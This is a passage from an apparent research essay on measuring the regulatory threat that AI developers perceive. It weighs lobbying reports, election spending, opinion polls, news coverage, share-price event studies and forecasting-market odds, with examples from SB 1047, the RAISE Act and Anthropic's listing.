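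Government contracts are another motive for lobbying. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company's reports for 2026 list Defense Department procurement and "supply chain risk" among the subjects it lobbied on. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold 2026, Semafor) reported that the AI companies were also lobbying on antitrust by the third quarter of 2026. Fear of an antitrust case wouldn't explain why a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, even though such a case could cost it a great deal.

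POGO's combined figure for the three companies can be badly misleading because it includes Nvidia, whose lobbying budget was seven times as large in 2025 as in 2024. One of the main decisions Nvidia faced in those years was whether the government would let it sell advanced chips to China, and the White House eventually allowed the sales. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's lobbying spending dropped from $1.9 million to $1.4 million. The combined figure therefore partly reflects a dispute over chip exports, so it would be safer to leave Nvidia out of any measure of the threat from safety rules.

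Data centres need permits and grid connections, and lobbying about them has grown quickly. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists naming data centres in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025 (Sludge, 2026). OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, notes that OpenAI went from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024 and that such growth coincided with the surge in data-centre construction. It also coincided with SB 1047 and the first safety frameworks, so a researcher can't tell from the number of lobbyists alone which mattered more.

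Counts of everyone who lobbies on AI have the same problem on a larger scale. Henshall reported that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. The increase may well reflect the prospect of regulation after ChatGPT appeared, but only a handful of those organisations develop advanced models. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered federally, had worked on AI issues, a category that includes data centres and self-driving cars.

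Some spending has several motives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were trying to deter regulation and to win government support in about equal measure, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, adds that both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted a friendly reception before the November elections.

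Even a company that lobbies only against one safety bill won't spend in proportion to the threat it perceives. Lobbying against a bill, like forestalling, is worthwhile only if it changes the bill's chances of passing. A developer that thinks a bill is certain to pass may therefore stop lobbying when the perceived threat is highest.

### Election spending

Companies and their executives can also try to change who writes the rules, usually through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. By April 2026 the technology industry had put more than $190 million into its super PACs, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The 11 companies that Issue One follows, together with their trade associations, spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months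 of that year.

The gap between lobbying and election spending is even wider for Anthropic. Earle (2026) reported in the *New York Post* article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The money came in two donations of $20 million, the second in late July 2026. The donations total more than 11 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, and they do not appear in the lobbying reports.

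Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, opposes candidates who want strict AI rules. Its early backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation would not appear even in a complete record of OpenAI's corporate spending.

The two sides opposed each other in a 2026 Democratic primary for Congress in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, part of an effort by Anthropic-affiliated groups that Earle puts at $10 million. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

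A researcher should record AI companies' election spending as two separate series, one for money in favour of regulation and one for money against it. Adding the two together would count support for regulation as fear of it. Subtracting one from the other would give zero if each side spent $10 million, although both evidently thought the outcome mattered.

Neither series shows how likely the donors thought regulation was. Donors who want rules have more reason to give when rules look unlikely to pass without help, while donors who fear rules have more reason to give when they look likely to pass. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future could therefore have spent the same amount even if their estimates of that likelihood were quite different, or if they shared an estimate but wanted opposite outcomes.

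Anthropic's reasons for wanting regulation are also disputed. Some members of Congress suspect that it is using safety to shut out competitors, and James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told the *Post* that regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors". In Denicolò's model, a firm wants strict standards for this reason, but a company that sincerely thought its technology was dangerous might make the same donations.

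Election spending can also change the threat. A legislator who watched the sponsor of an AI law lose a primary might be less willing to sponsor one, in which case heavy spending in June would lead to fewer bills the next year. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, thinks the industry intends this effect. Donation dates are more useful than advertisement dates for studying expectations, because a company decides how much to donate long before the group spends the money. Public First Action, for example, had still not spent most of its money in September.

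### Counting reports that name a bill

Researchers can use the text of lobbying reports to measure perceived threat more narrowly than with total spending, which is a poor proxy. They can choose a bill that would bind developers, find every report that names it, and count those reports by company and quarter. A company that starts naming a bill soon after it leaves committee has probably noticed that the bill's chances of passing have improved.

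Anthropic's two reports from 2026 show what such a count would include. The first names three numbered bills, and the second names 12. Judging by their titles, three of the 12 concern export controls, three defence or intelligence, three jobs, two children, and one critical infrastructure. None looks like a general safety law for frontier models. The rise from three bills to 12 therefore suggests that Congress was considering more kinds of AI legislation, but it is only weak evidence that Anthropic expected Congress to require safeguards.

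The second report also adds a line on "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" and adds cybersecurity to an existing line. Both changes fit the White House's response to Anthropic's Mythos model that spring. As with risk factors in annual reports, comparing the wording from one quarter to the next is more informative here than the 26% rise in spending.

The method works badly for companies that name few bills. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright in its computer-industry entry, but names no bill there. The difference from Anthropic's reports could come from how each company's staff fill in the form, so a researcher who compared the two might wrongly conclude that Anthropic was following Congress closely and OpenAI wasn't. It is better to compare each company with its own earlier reports. Counting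 bills also doesn't measure effort, since a bill appears in the report whether the company held one meeting on it or 50.

Each mention then has to be paired with the developer's position on the bill, which must come from public letters, testimony or statements because the form doesn't include it. If eight developers name a bill, and six oppose it while two support it, the six opponents are probably the ones that saw it as a threat. Legis1 notes that Anthropic supported state AI safety laws and opposed a federal ban on them, so its lobbying on preemption counts in the opposite direction from that of a company that wanted the ban.

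Developers' positions can change as legislators amend a bill, so each coded position needs a date. Lansing counts Anthropic as an opponent of SB 1047, which fits the letter Anthropic sent in July 2024 asking for substantial amendments. In August, after legislators had adopted some of them, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A single code for Anthropic would therefore be wrong for one of the two months. OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill in August, arguing that such rules should be federal.

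Henshall found that technology companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Coding companies' positions from public statements will therefore make them look friendlier to regulation than they are. Explicit statements of opposition are more reliable than statements of support, because opposing a safety bill is usually worse for a company's reputation.

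### Lobbying in the states

The bills that would have bound developers most directly were in California and New York, and federal reports mostly leave out lobbying in those states. In California, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with the state, in which they give their total payments and name the bills they lobbied on. Like federal reports, these don't divide the total between bills.

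SB 1047 was introduced in the first quarter of 2024, passed the Senate in the second, and passed the Assembly and was vetoed in the third, so its progress lines up unusually well with quarterly lobbying reports. A developer that took the bill seriously should have started naming it in its reports by the second quarter and spent the most on lobbying in the third.

Lobbying in Sacramento usually peaks in the third quarter anyway, because the legislature finishes its work in August or September. To separate the bill from the calendar, a researcher can use the same company's spending a year earlier:

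rise linked to the bill = (Q3 2024 − Q1 2024) − (Q3 2023 − Q1 2023)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's spending on state lobbying rose from $40,000 to $60,000 between those quarters in 2023 and from $50,000 to $180,000 in 2024. The rise linked to the bill is the 2024 increase minus the 2023 increase, or $130,000 − $20,000 = $110,000. Other AI bills that California was considering in 2024 could account for some of that, so the estimate is more convincing if the company's lobbying reports name few of them. The calculation also requires the company to have been lobbying in Sacramento in early 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun lobbying anywhere. A developer that left its lobbying to a trade association would show no rise.

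SB 53 is harder to study this way. Legislators added and dropped the requirement for outside evaluation within the third quarter of 2025, so a company's lobbying total for that quarter covers both the period when the bill looked expensive and the period when it looked mild. The report's list of bills doesn't separate the two either, because SB 53 would appear once whichever version the company had lobbied on.

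The date a company first registers to lobby may be more useful where quarterly totals are too coarse. Anthropic first registered in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The state legislature had passed the RAISE Act, its bill on frontier models, the month before, and the governor didn't sign it until December. Anthropic therefore registered while the governor was still deciding and could ask for changes. This timing suggests that it thought the bill had a real chance of becoming law, whether it wanted the bill signed or weakened. But Bloomberg Law also describes the industry preparing for New York's 2026 session, and a company preparing for that session might have registered in July even if the RAISE Act had failed.

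## Public opinion and news attention

Legislators depend on voters, so a developer trying to predict next year's bills might look at what the public thinks of AI now. Opinion polls are public, and companies have little control over their results. Using them as a proxy for the perceived threat assumes that the public worries about AI, that legislators respond to the worry, and that firms foresee the response.

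Public worry may correlate only weakly with a developer's estimate of the regulatory threat, even when both correlate fairly well with legislators' activity. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between worry and legislators' activity, and 0.6 between that activity and the developer's estimate. If worry affects the estimate only through legislators' activity, worry and the estimate have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Polls would then account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in the estimate.

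### What the polls have found

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest comparable American series. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a shorter series on whether AI does more harm than good.

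| % of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Pew: more excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |

Pew worded its question differently in 2021, when it defined AI as computer programs that learn tasks people do. The change probably mattered little, because the new wording produced nearly the same result a year later. Concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has changed little since.

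Gallup's figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, then rose by eight. A researcher using it would conclude that public pressure on developers eased and then returned, which happens to match the course of federal policy. A researcher using Pew's figure would conclude that the pressure had not changed. Gallup's figure was also at its lowest in 2025, the year California enacted its law on frontier models.

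The wording of a question affects its results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen participants. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, leaving 39% who saw more harm and 9% who saw more good. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but a researcher who switched from Gallup to Quinnipiac partway through a series would record a 16-point rise in negative views even if opinion had not changed.

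Questions about the pace of AI have the same problem. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026 in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In February, Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found 63% saying "too quickly". These similar figures don't establish that opinion stayed flat, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Results can also differ within a month. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May. Three weeks later, a similar question got that answer from 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents, which implies a total of about 65%.

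Support for regulation is the public attitude most closely related to the threat that developers face, but there is no long series of polls on it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey from the summer of 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% thought regulation had not gone far enough and 21% thought it had gone too far. The two questions differ too much to treat the seven-point gap as a trend. Pew has repeated a question about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and the share of people with little or none rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. These people may want stricter rules or may think that rules are pointless.

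In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, but voters were split over who should oversee it. The technology industry itself was chosen by 28%, state governments by 26%, Congress by 24% and the president by 11%. The largest group therefore preferred the kind of self-regulation that developers were already offering.

### Worry that doesn't decide votes

Legislators have more reason to act on an opinion if people will vote on it. Political scientists therefore distinguish what people think about an issue (their attitude) from how highly they rank it against other issues (its salience). Many people have opinions about AI, but few rank it highly.

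Roser reports that 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when Gallup's monthly poll asked people in July 2026 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. The technology category reached 1% in April and stayed below 0.5% in every other month from January.

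Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted people who fear losing their jobs to AI under unemployment, but only 1% of respondents named unemployment in July. AI was not voters' top concern in the autumn either. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) put inflation at the top.

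A poll can show that most people consider an issue important without showing that it is salient to them. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, which they could do because the poll didn't make them choose between the two. A question that makes people rank issues, or name only one, is a better guide to how they will vote.

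Data centres may be an exception. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. If voters care most about building sites and their electricity bills, legislators can satisfy them without addressing safety testing. That fits recent state laws, many of which concern data centres and very few of which concern frontier models.

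Salience could also rise quickly if a party took up the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The political scientist Matt Levendusky told ScienceBlog that he saw "real potential rewards to either party" for convincing the public that it had the right approach. A developer worried about the next few years might therefore take the polls more seriously than July's salience figure alone would justify.

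### How far policy follows opinion

Research on American policy gives developers some reason to discount majority opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43% of the time. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no independent effect.

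Other political scientists dispute that last finding. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, point out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the same questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way about 53% of the time. The 43% figure doesn't depend on this dispute. It also matters more for AI, because most proposals for AI rules would change the law, and American institutions make that difficult.

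Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared opinion with policy on 39 questions and found that states did what the majority wanted only about half the time. States were more responsive on salient issues. AI safety has majority support but low salience, so we would expect a weak response, and Congress's response has been weak so far.

Legislators also care more about some voters than others, and Pew's national total stayed flat despite a large shift between the parties. According to Pew Research Center, 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023, while Republican concern fell by nine points over the next two years. Roser notes that by June 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. Republicans controlled Congress in 2025 and 2026, and Democrats controlled California's legislature. The threat of regulation could therefore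 have fallen in Washington and risen in Sacramento while the national average held steady at about 51%.

Opinion may also follow politicians. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, 66% of Republicans said "too fast", compared with 54% in AP-NORC's September poll. President Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax ten days before AP-NORC began interviewing. His statement may have changed some of his supporters' minds, but the two pollsters also recruit people differently, and that alone could explain the gap.

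It's less clear whether developers pay attention to polls. They and their executives have put money into elections, which suggests that they care how voters see AI. But once a bill exists, a company's lobbyists can ask legislators how they intend to vote, which is much more informative than a national survey. Polls are probably most useful to a company before anyone has drafted a bill. In a threat index, polls should be used with hearings and statements to estimate a bill's chance of passing.

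### Why a poll can't date a change in threat

Pew asked its question in mid-August 2024, when SB 1047 was close to a vote in the full Assembly, and again in June 2025. Between the two surveys, the bill's weight in the invented index described earlier rose to $100 million and then fell to zero, and federal policy turned against safety requirements. The share of Americans more concerned than excited went from 51% to 50%.

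The June 2026 survey took place while export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline. Concern was at 52%, two points higher than a year earlier. The rise may be sampling error, because one survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points and the difference between two surveys of that size has a margin of about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2).

The regulatory threat and public concern about AI rose together once, in 2023. Pew's surveys before and after the rise were more than seven months apart. Between them, the Senate held hearings, and AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House ten days before the second survey began. Annual surveys are too infrequent to show whether public worry pushed politicians to act or weeks of hearings and warnings worried the public.

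Some polls suggest that public opinion about AI can change quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a report on a mid-September survey, describes such a change in its title. A monthly question with fixed wording would detect such a change, but most comparable survey series are annual.

### News coverage as a faster measure

Researchers can count news stories by the day, which makes coverage a better match for the dates of safeguards. The count should come from a fixed set of outlets and allow for how much they publish:

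attention = stories about regulating AI developers / all stories

Erfle and McMillan (1990) used television coverage in this way to study American oil companies during the price shocks of the late 1970s. Their study, which Ellison and Wolfram summarise, compared heating oil, which households buy and whose price they notice, with the oil that electric utilities buy, which is much less visible to the public. It also compared large domestic companies with small or foreign ones. Erfle and McMillan argued that the large domestic companies had more influence over government policy and public opinion, and so had more to gain from restraint.

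One study found that when evening television programmes covered the oil shock heavily, large domestic oil companies were more likely to lower the price of heating oil relative to the price they charged utilities. Comparing the two prices, and comparing these companies with other sellers, helps to rule out other causes such as a fall in the cost of crude oil, which should lower both prices and affect every seller.

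Suppose, with invented numbers, that in weeks of heavy coverage the large companies cut the price of heating oil by 3 cents a gallon relative to utility oil, and the small and foreign companies cut it by 1 cent. The 2-cent difference is the estimate of what the large companies gave up per gallon because of public attention. A study like this is very difficult without a measure of pressure that varies over time. Ellison and Wolfram cite Olmstead and Rhode, who suspected that oil companies had held prices down in 1920 to avoid government intervention but concluded that this was "nearly impossible to test".

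Ellison and Wolfram object that television coverage may itself depend on oil prices. If a jump in the price of heating oil increases coverage and the price then falls by itself, the companies will appear to have responded to the coverage. But if programmes cover oil most while prices are still high, heavy coverage will coincide with high prices, and the companies' restraint will look smaller than it was.

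The objection is more serious for AI, because developers create much of the news about themselves. A company that publishes a safety framework gets stories about the framework, so coverage and safeguards rise in the same week even if nobody at the company feared a law. A researcher can reduce the problem by leaving out stories about a company's own announcements and using coverage from the weeks before a safeguard appeared. These steps don't help if journalists learn of a safeguard early, or if a company delays publishing one until the press is paying attention.

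Researchers can get around this problem by using news unrelated to AI. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found that the American government was less likely to send aid after a natural disaster when other events, such as the Olympic Games, crowded it out of the news. AI developers don't control when the Olympics take place or a war breaks out. If they publish fewer safeguards when such events push AI regulation out of the news, public attention is probably part of the reason they publish safeguards. However, they may only be delaying publication until more people will notice.

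## Share prices and forecasting markets

Market prices change every trading day, so they can show whether a threat rose in May or in September, which annual polls can't. Prices also reflect what people are willing to bet on, whereas someone who gives a pollster a careless answer loses nothing. They respond mainly to surprises, because investors have already allowed for what they expected. This makes it easier to date a change in the threat, but a law everyone expected may not move share prices at all on the day it passes.

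A developer's share price should fall when a costly rule becomes more likely or more expensive, so it reflects both the chance of regulation and its cost. On a forecasting market, people trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a bill becomes law. The contract's price reflects only how likely that is.

### How an event study works

An event study infers the effect of news from how far a company's shares move beyond the market's own movement. The researcher first uses a period before the news to estimate how the shares usually move with the market:

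predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the shares' average return on a day when the market is flat, and β is how many percent they usually move when the market moves 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days allows for news that leaks early or takes time to understand.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a committee approves a bill, the market rises 0.5% and the developer's shares fall 1.4%. The predicted return was 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −2.0%. If the company was worth $100 billion, it is now worth $2 billion less than the market's rise predicted.

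The bill would cost more than $2 billion, because investors already saw some chance of it and still don't regard it as certain:

cost of the rule = loss in value / change in the rule's probability

If the vote raised the bill's chance of passing from 20% to 40%, the implied cost is $10 billion. The share price alone isn't enough to separate the cost from the change in probability, but a forecasting market might provide an estimate of that change.

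Shares also move for no obvious reason. If the developer's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points a day, a researcher would normally want a fall of at least 3%, twice that amount, before attributing it to the vote. Over 11 days the threshold rises to about 10% (3% × √11). Averaging across several companies reduces this noise if the news affects them all.

### Credit cards and prescription drugs

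*Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market* (Stango, 2002) used event studies to examine a threat that appeared suddenly. On November 11, 1991, President George H. W. Bush said he would like to see credit card rates come down. Two days later the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8%. Stango searched major newspapers for articles mentioning both Bush and credit cards, and found none from the first 11 days of November and 140 from the rest of the month.

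Stango estimated each issuer's usual relationship with the market from 250 earlier trading days. Over the 11 trading days that began on November 12, the issuers' shares fell by 10.61% and the market by 3.89%. After accounting for the usual relationship, the abnormal return was −5.42%. But most newspapers also blamed the proposed cap for the market's fall, because investors feared that banks would lend less and the whole economy would suffer. If they were right, subtracting the market's movement would remove part of the cap's effect. When Stango compared the issuers' returns only with their own past average, the abnormal return was −10.49%. Both estimates were statistically significant, and the true figure probably lies between them. Either is a large loss, because most of the issuers held only about 10% of their assets in card loans, although cards were more profitable than the rest of their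 business.

Lobbying by the banks and a retraction from the White House soon made the cap unlikely to pass the House. Many members of Congress still wanted to return to the issue if rates stayed high, and Stango dates the end of the threat to April 27, 1992. He compared three rate cuts that large issuers announced before then, and that he could separate from the original news, with 13 that large issuers announced at other times between 1986 and 1996.

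| Average abnormal return in the five trading days after a rate cut | During the threat | At other times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company that cut its rate | +11.1% | +0.1% |
| Its rivals | +4.1% | −0.8% |

The rivals' gain is the most persuasive result, because a competitor's price cut is normally bad news. Investors seem to have thought each cut made regulation less likely for the whole industry. The rivals' shares also rose more after larger cuts, and the issuers that had lost most in November tended to gain most.

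However, three cuts is a very small sample. Bank One announced another on April 28, the day after Stango's end date, and if it is counted as a cut made under threat, the gains are smaller and less significant. One of the three cuts came from AT&T, which Stango left out of his share portfolio because cards were too small a part of its business. The figure for companies that cut their rates may therefore be based on only two companies.

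Other threats build up slowly. Ellison and Mullin (2001) studied drug makers' shares over the year in which President Clinton's advisers drew up his health plan. Ellison and Wolfram report that, on one measure, the shares fell by over 40% relative to the market, most steeply in spring 1993, after leaks that the plan would control drug prices. A study of any single day would have missed most of this decline. Over a whole year, other events are more likely to affect share prices too, but Ellison and Mullin argue that health reform was by far the most important event for these companies at the time.

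The plan Clinton presented in September 1993 contained no price controls on drugs, and the legislation failed a year later. Investors had priced in a threat that never materialised, and a measure of perceived threat should capture such cases.

### Share-price studies of AI regulation

Nobody seems to have published an event study of SB 1047, SB 53 or the American executive orders on AI. The closest studies cover European rules, news about AI risks in general, and model releases.

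*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines share returns in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns on the announcement. The effect was stronger for companies with earlier experience of compliance, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. Investors apparently thought that these companies would cope with the rules better than their competitors. This is the opposite of what we would expect if news of regulation always hurt companies expanding into AI. However, the paper compares companies with each other, so the average company could still have lost value. The proposal also came more than a year before ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about developers of frontier models.

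News about AI policy may even lift shares by reducing uncertainty. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and estimated how closely each company's shares moved with each type of news. Only the category labelled "misinformation" had a reliable link with returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences. Despite its label, coverage in this category peaked around policy news such as the EU AI Act, executive orders and the voluntary commitments. Shen suggests that such news made policy clearer, and that investors want extra returns for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear. This is plausible, but Shen inferred it from the peaks and didn't test it directly. The category for the safety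 of AI systems, which is closest to the subject of SB 1047, produced no usable measure.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) offers a way to study how share prices react to AI news while the main developers are private. It groups listed companies by how strongly their shares move with AI shares, then compares the groups' returns around model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers. The most exposed companies outperformed the others by more around those dates than at other times. A researcher could use the dates of bills and orders instead, although the exposed group might include many companies that a safety law wouldn't bind.

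The share prices of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would probably not reveal the effect of a bill like SB 1047, because each company was worth more than $1 trillion in 2024. In the invented index for SB 1047, the Assembly's vote raised the chance of a $200 million cost from 40% to 50%. That should have reduced a developer's value by $20 million, or 0.002% of $1 trillion. With the 3% threshold from the earlier example, only a loss of at least $30 billion would stand out. Finding no effect would therefore not show that these companies were unconcerned.

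The veto would be hard to interpret even with a more sensitive measure. Forecasters commenting on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* argued over whether Newsom was calling for a stronger or a weaker bill in his message. An investor who expected a stricter bill the next year had less reason to buy shares.

### Odds on AI bills

A contract on a forecasting market usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 23 cents implies a chance of roughly 23%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses mostly play money. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities without betting.

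The odds on SB 1047 show why these sites are useful. A participant in the forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* cited a base rate of 15% for the governor's vetoes. Forecasters thought a veto of this bill was much more likely, and another participant pointed to Newsom's national ambitions and his sole control over the decision. A snapshot of Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* from before the decision shows a 77% chance that he would veto the bill, 17% that he would sign it, and 6% that it would become law without his signature.

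If the bill would cost $200 million, its weight in the index would be $170 million using the base rate, $100 million assuming a 50% chance of a veto, and $46 million using the Manifold odds. The forecasts are probably better than the base rate, which doesn't account for how fiercely the bill was contested, but only 35 people had traded on the Manifold question.

Other AI questions also attracted little trading. The table's Polymarket figures come from Struct, a site that displays the platform's trades. Its Kalshi figure comes from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and the remaining figures come from Manifold itself.

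| Question | Platform | Chance of yes | Traders | Amount traded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 becomes law by September 30, 2024 | Polymarket | – | 519 | $554,000 |
| Newsom signs SB 1047 or lets it become law | Manifold | 23% | 35 | 23,000 (play money) |
| A federal AI safety bill becomes law in 2025 | Polymarket | – | 499 | $110,000 |
| The moratorium on state AI laws is enacted by July 14, 2025 | Manifold | – | 61 | 120,000 (play money) |
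| Congress preempts state AI laws by January 3, 2027 | Manifold | 38%, later 24% | 6, later 13 | 2,300 (play money) |
| AI regulation becomes federal law by January 1, 2027 | Kalshi | 32% in early 2026 | – | – |

Polymarket and Kalshi together handled about $44 billion in contracts in 2025, according to NCSL's *Prediction Markets A New Frontier*. The contract on a federal AI safety bill accounted for about one dollar in every 400,000 of that total. The average trade on SB 1047 was about $165, and some trades were made when the outcome was nearly certain. One trader bought 500 contracts against the bill at 99.9 cents each.

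In such a thin market, a price can change without any news. Polymarket's contract on a federal AI safety law before 2027 fell seven points to 23 cents in one day, with a listed volume of $151.51, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Experts interviewed for KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor’s Race?* also warned that these markets are vulnerable to manipulation. A researcher should use averages over a week or more and disregard price jumps on very little trading.

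The wording of a contract can matter as much as its price. The Kalshi contract would pay out if Congress stopped chatbots from dealing with customers, which has little to do with testing models for dangerous capabilities. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* excludes executive orders but counts a law that overrides only a few state rules. Discounting the $110 million of state bills in the earlier example by its odds would put the threat from the states at $68 million when the odds were 38% and at $84 million when they were 24%. The 23% rise may reflect little more than the opinions of seven new traders. Both figures are also too low if traders had a narrow law in mind.

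Some questions opened too late to be useful. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) covered the moratorium on state AI laws but opened on June 30, just before the Senate voted it down. For expectations earlier that month, a researcher would have to use Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by July 14, 2025?*, where traders were debating whether Senate rules would allow the provision.

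### Anthropic before and after its listing

While Anthropic was still private, people could bet on its value through a contract on the site Ventuals that tracked what the company would be worth when it listed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, or 14%, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, then recovered within a day or two. An event study would therefore have shown a severe threat if it covered only the first day, but almost none if it covered the whole week.

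The recovery doesn't show that traders thought the threat had passed. The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity, and its Claude app rose to the top of the App Store. Traders may have decided that new customers would make up for lost government contracts, or that the order was legally much narrower than the Defense Secretary had suggested. Forecasters gave the designation only about a 28% chance of surviving in court.

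The shares of Anthropic's investors would have been a poor substitute. Amazon and Google each owned about a tenth of the company, so a $75 billion fall in its value would have cost each of them about $7.5 billion. That is less than 0.4% of a company worth $2 trillion, well within the ordinary daily movement of its share price.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after it had raised $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The company was worth $1.5 trillion at the start of trading (Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026)). The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83 (Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026)). A jump like that reflects demand for a new share, so the first days of trading can't serve as a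 baseline. Stango's design needs prices from about 270 earlier trading days, which Anthropic won't have until around December 2027. A researcher could use a shorter baseline, but the predicted returns would be less reliable.

The listing came after all eight American episodes, so Anthropic's share price can't show how investors reacted to any of them. It will be more useful for measuring future threats, because shares in specialist companies react more strongly to rules on their main product. Stango notes that when a rumour spread in 1993 that Clinton was reconsidering a cap on credit card rates, shares in three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11% in a day. They recovered the next day, after the White House denied the rumour.

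Even so, Anthropic is now so valuable that most safety laws would barely affect its share price. A rule certain to cost it $1 billion would take less than 0.1% off a value of $1.5 trillion. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of three percentage points a day, only news that changed its value by about 6%, or $90 billion, would stand out from normal daily movements. A long ban on selling its main models might have an effect that large, but a requirement to publish a safety framework would not.

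### Investors' beliefs and managers' beliefs

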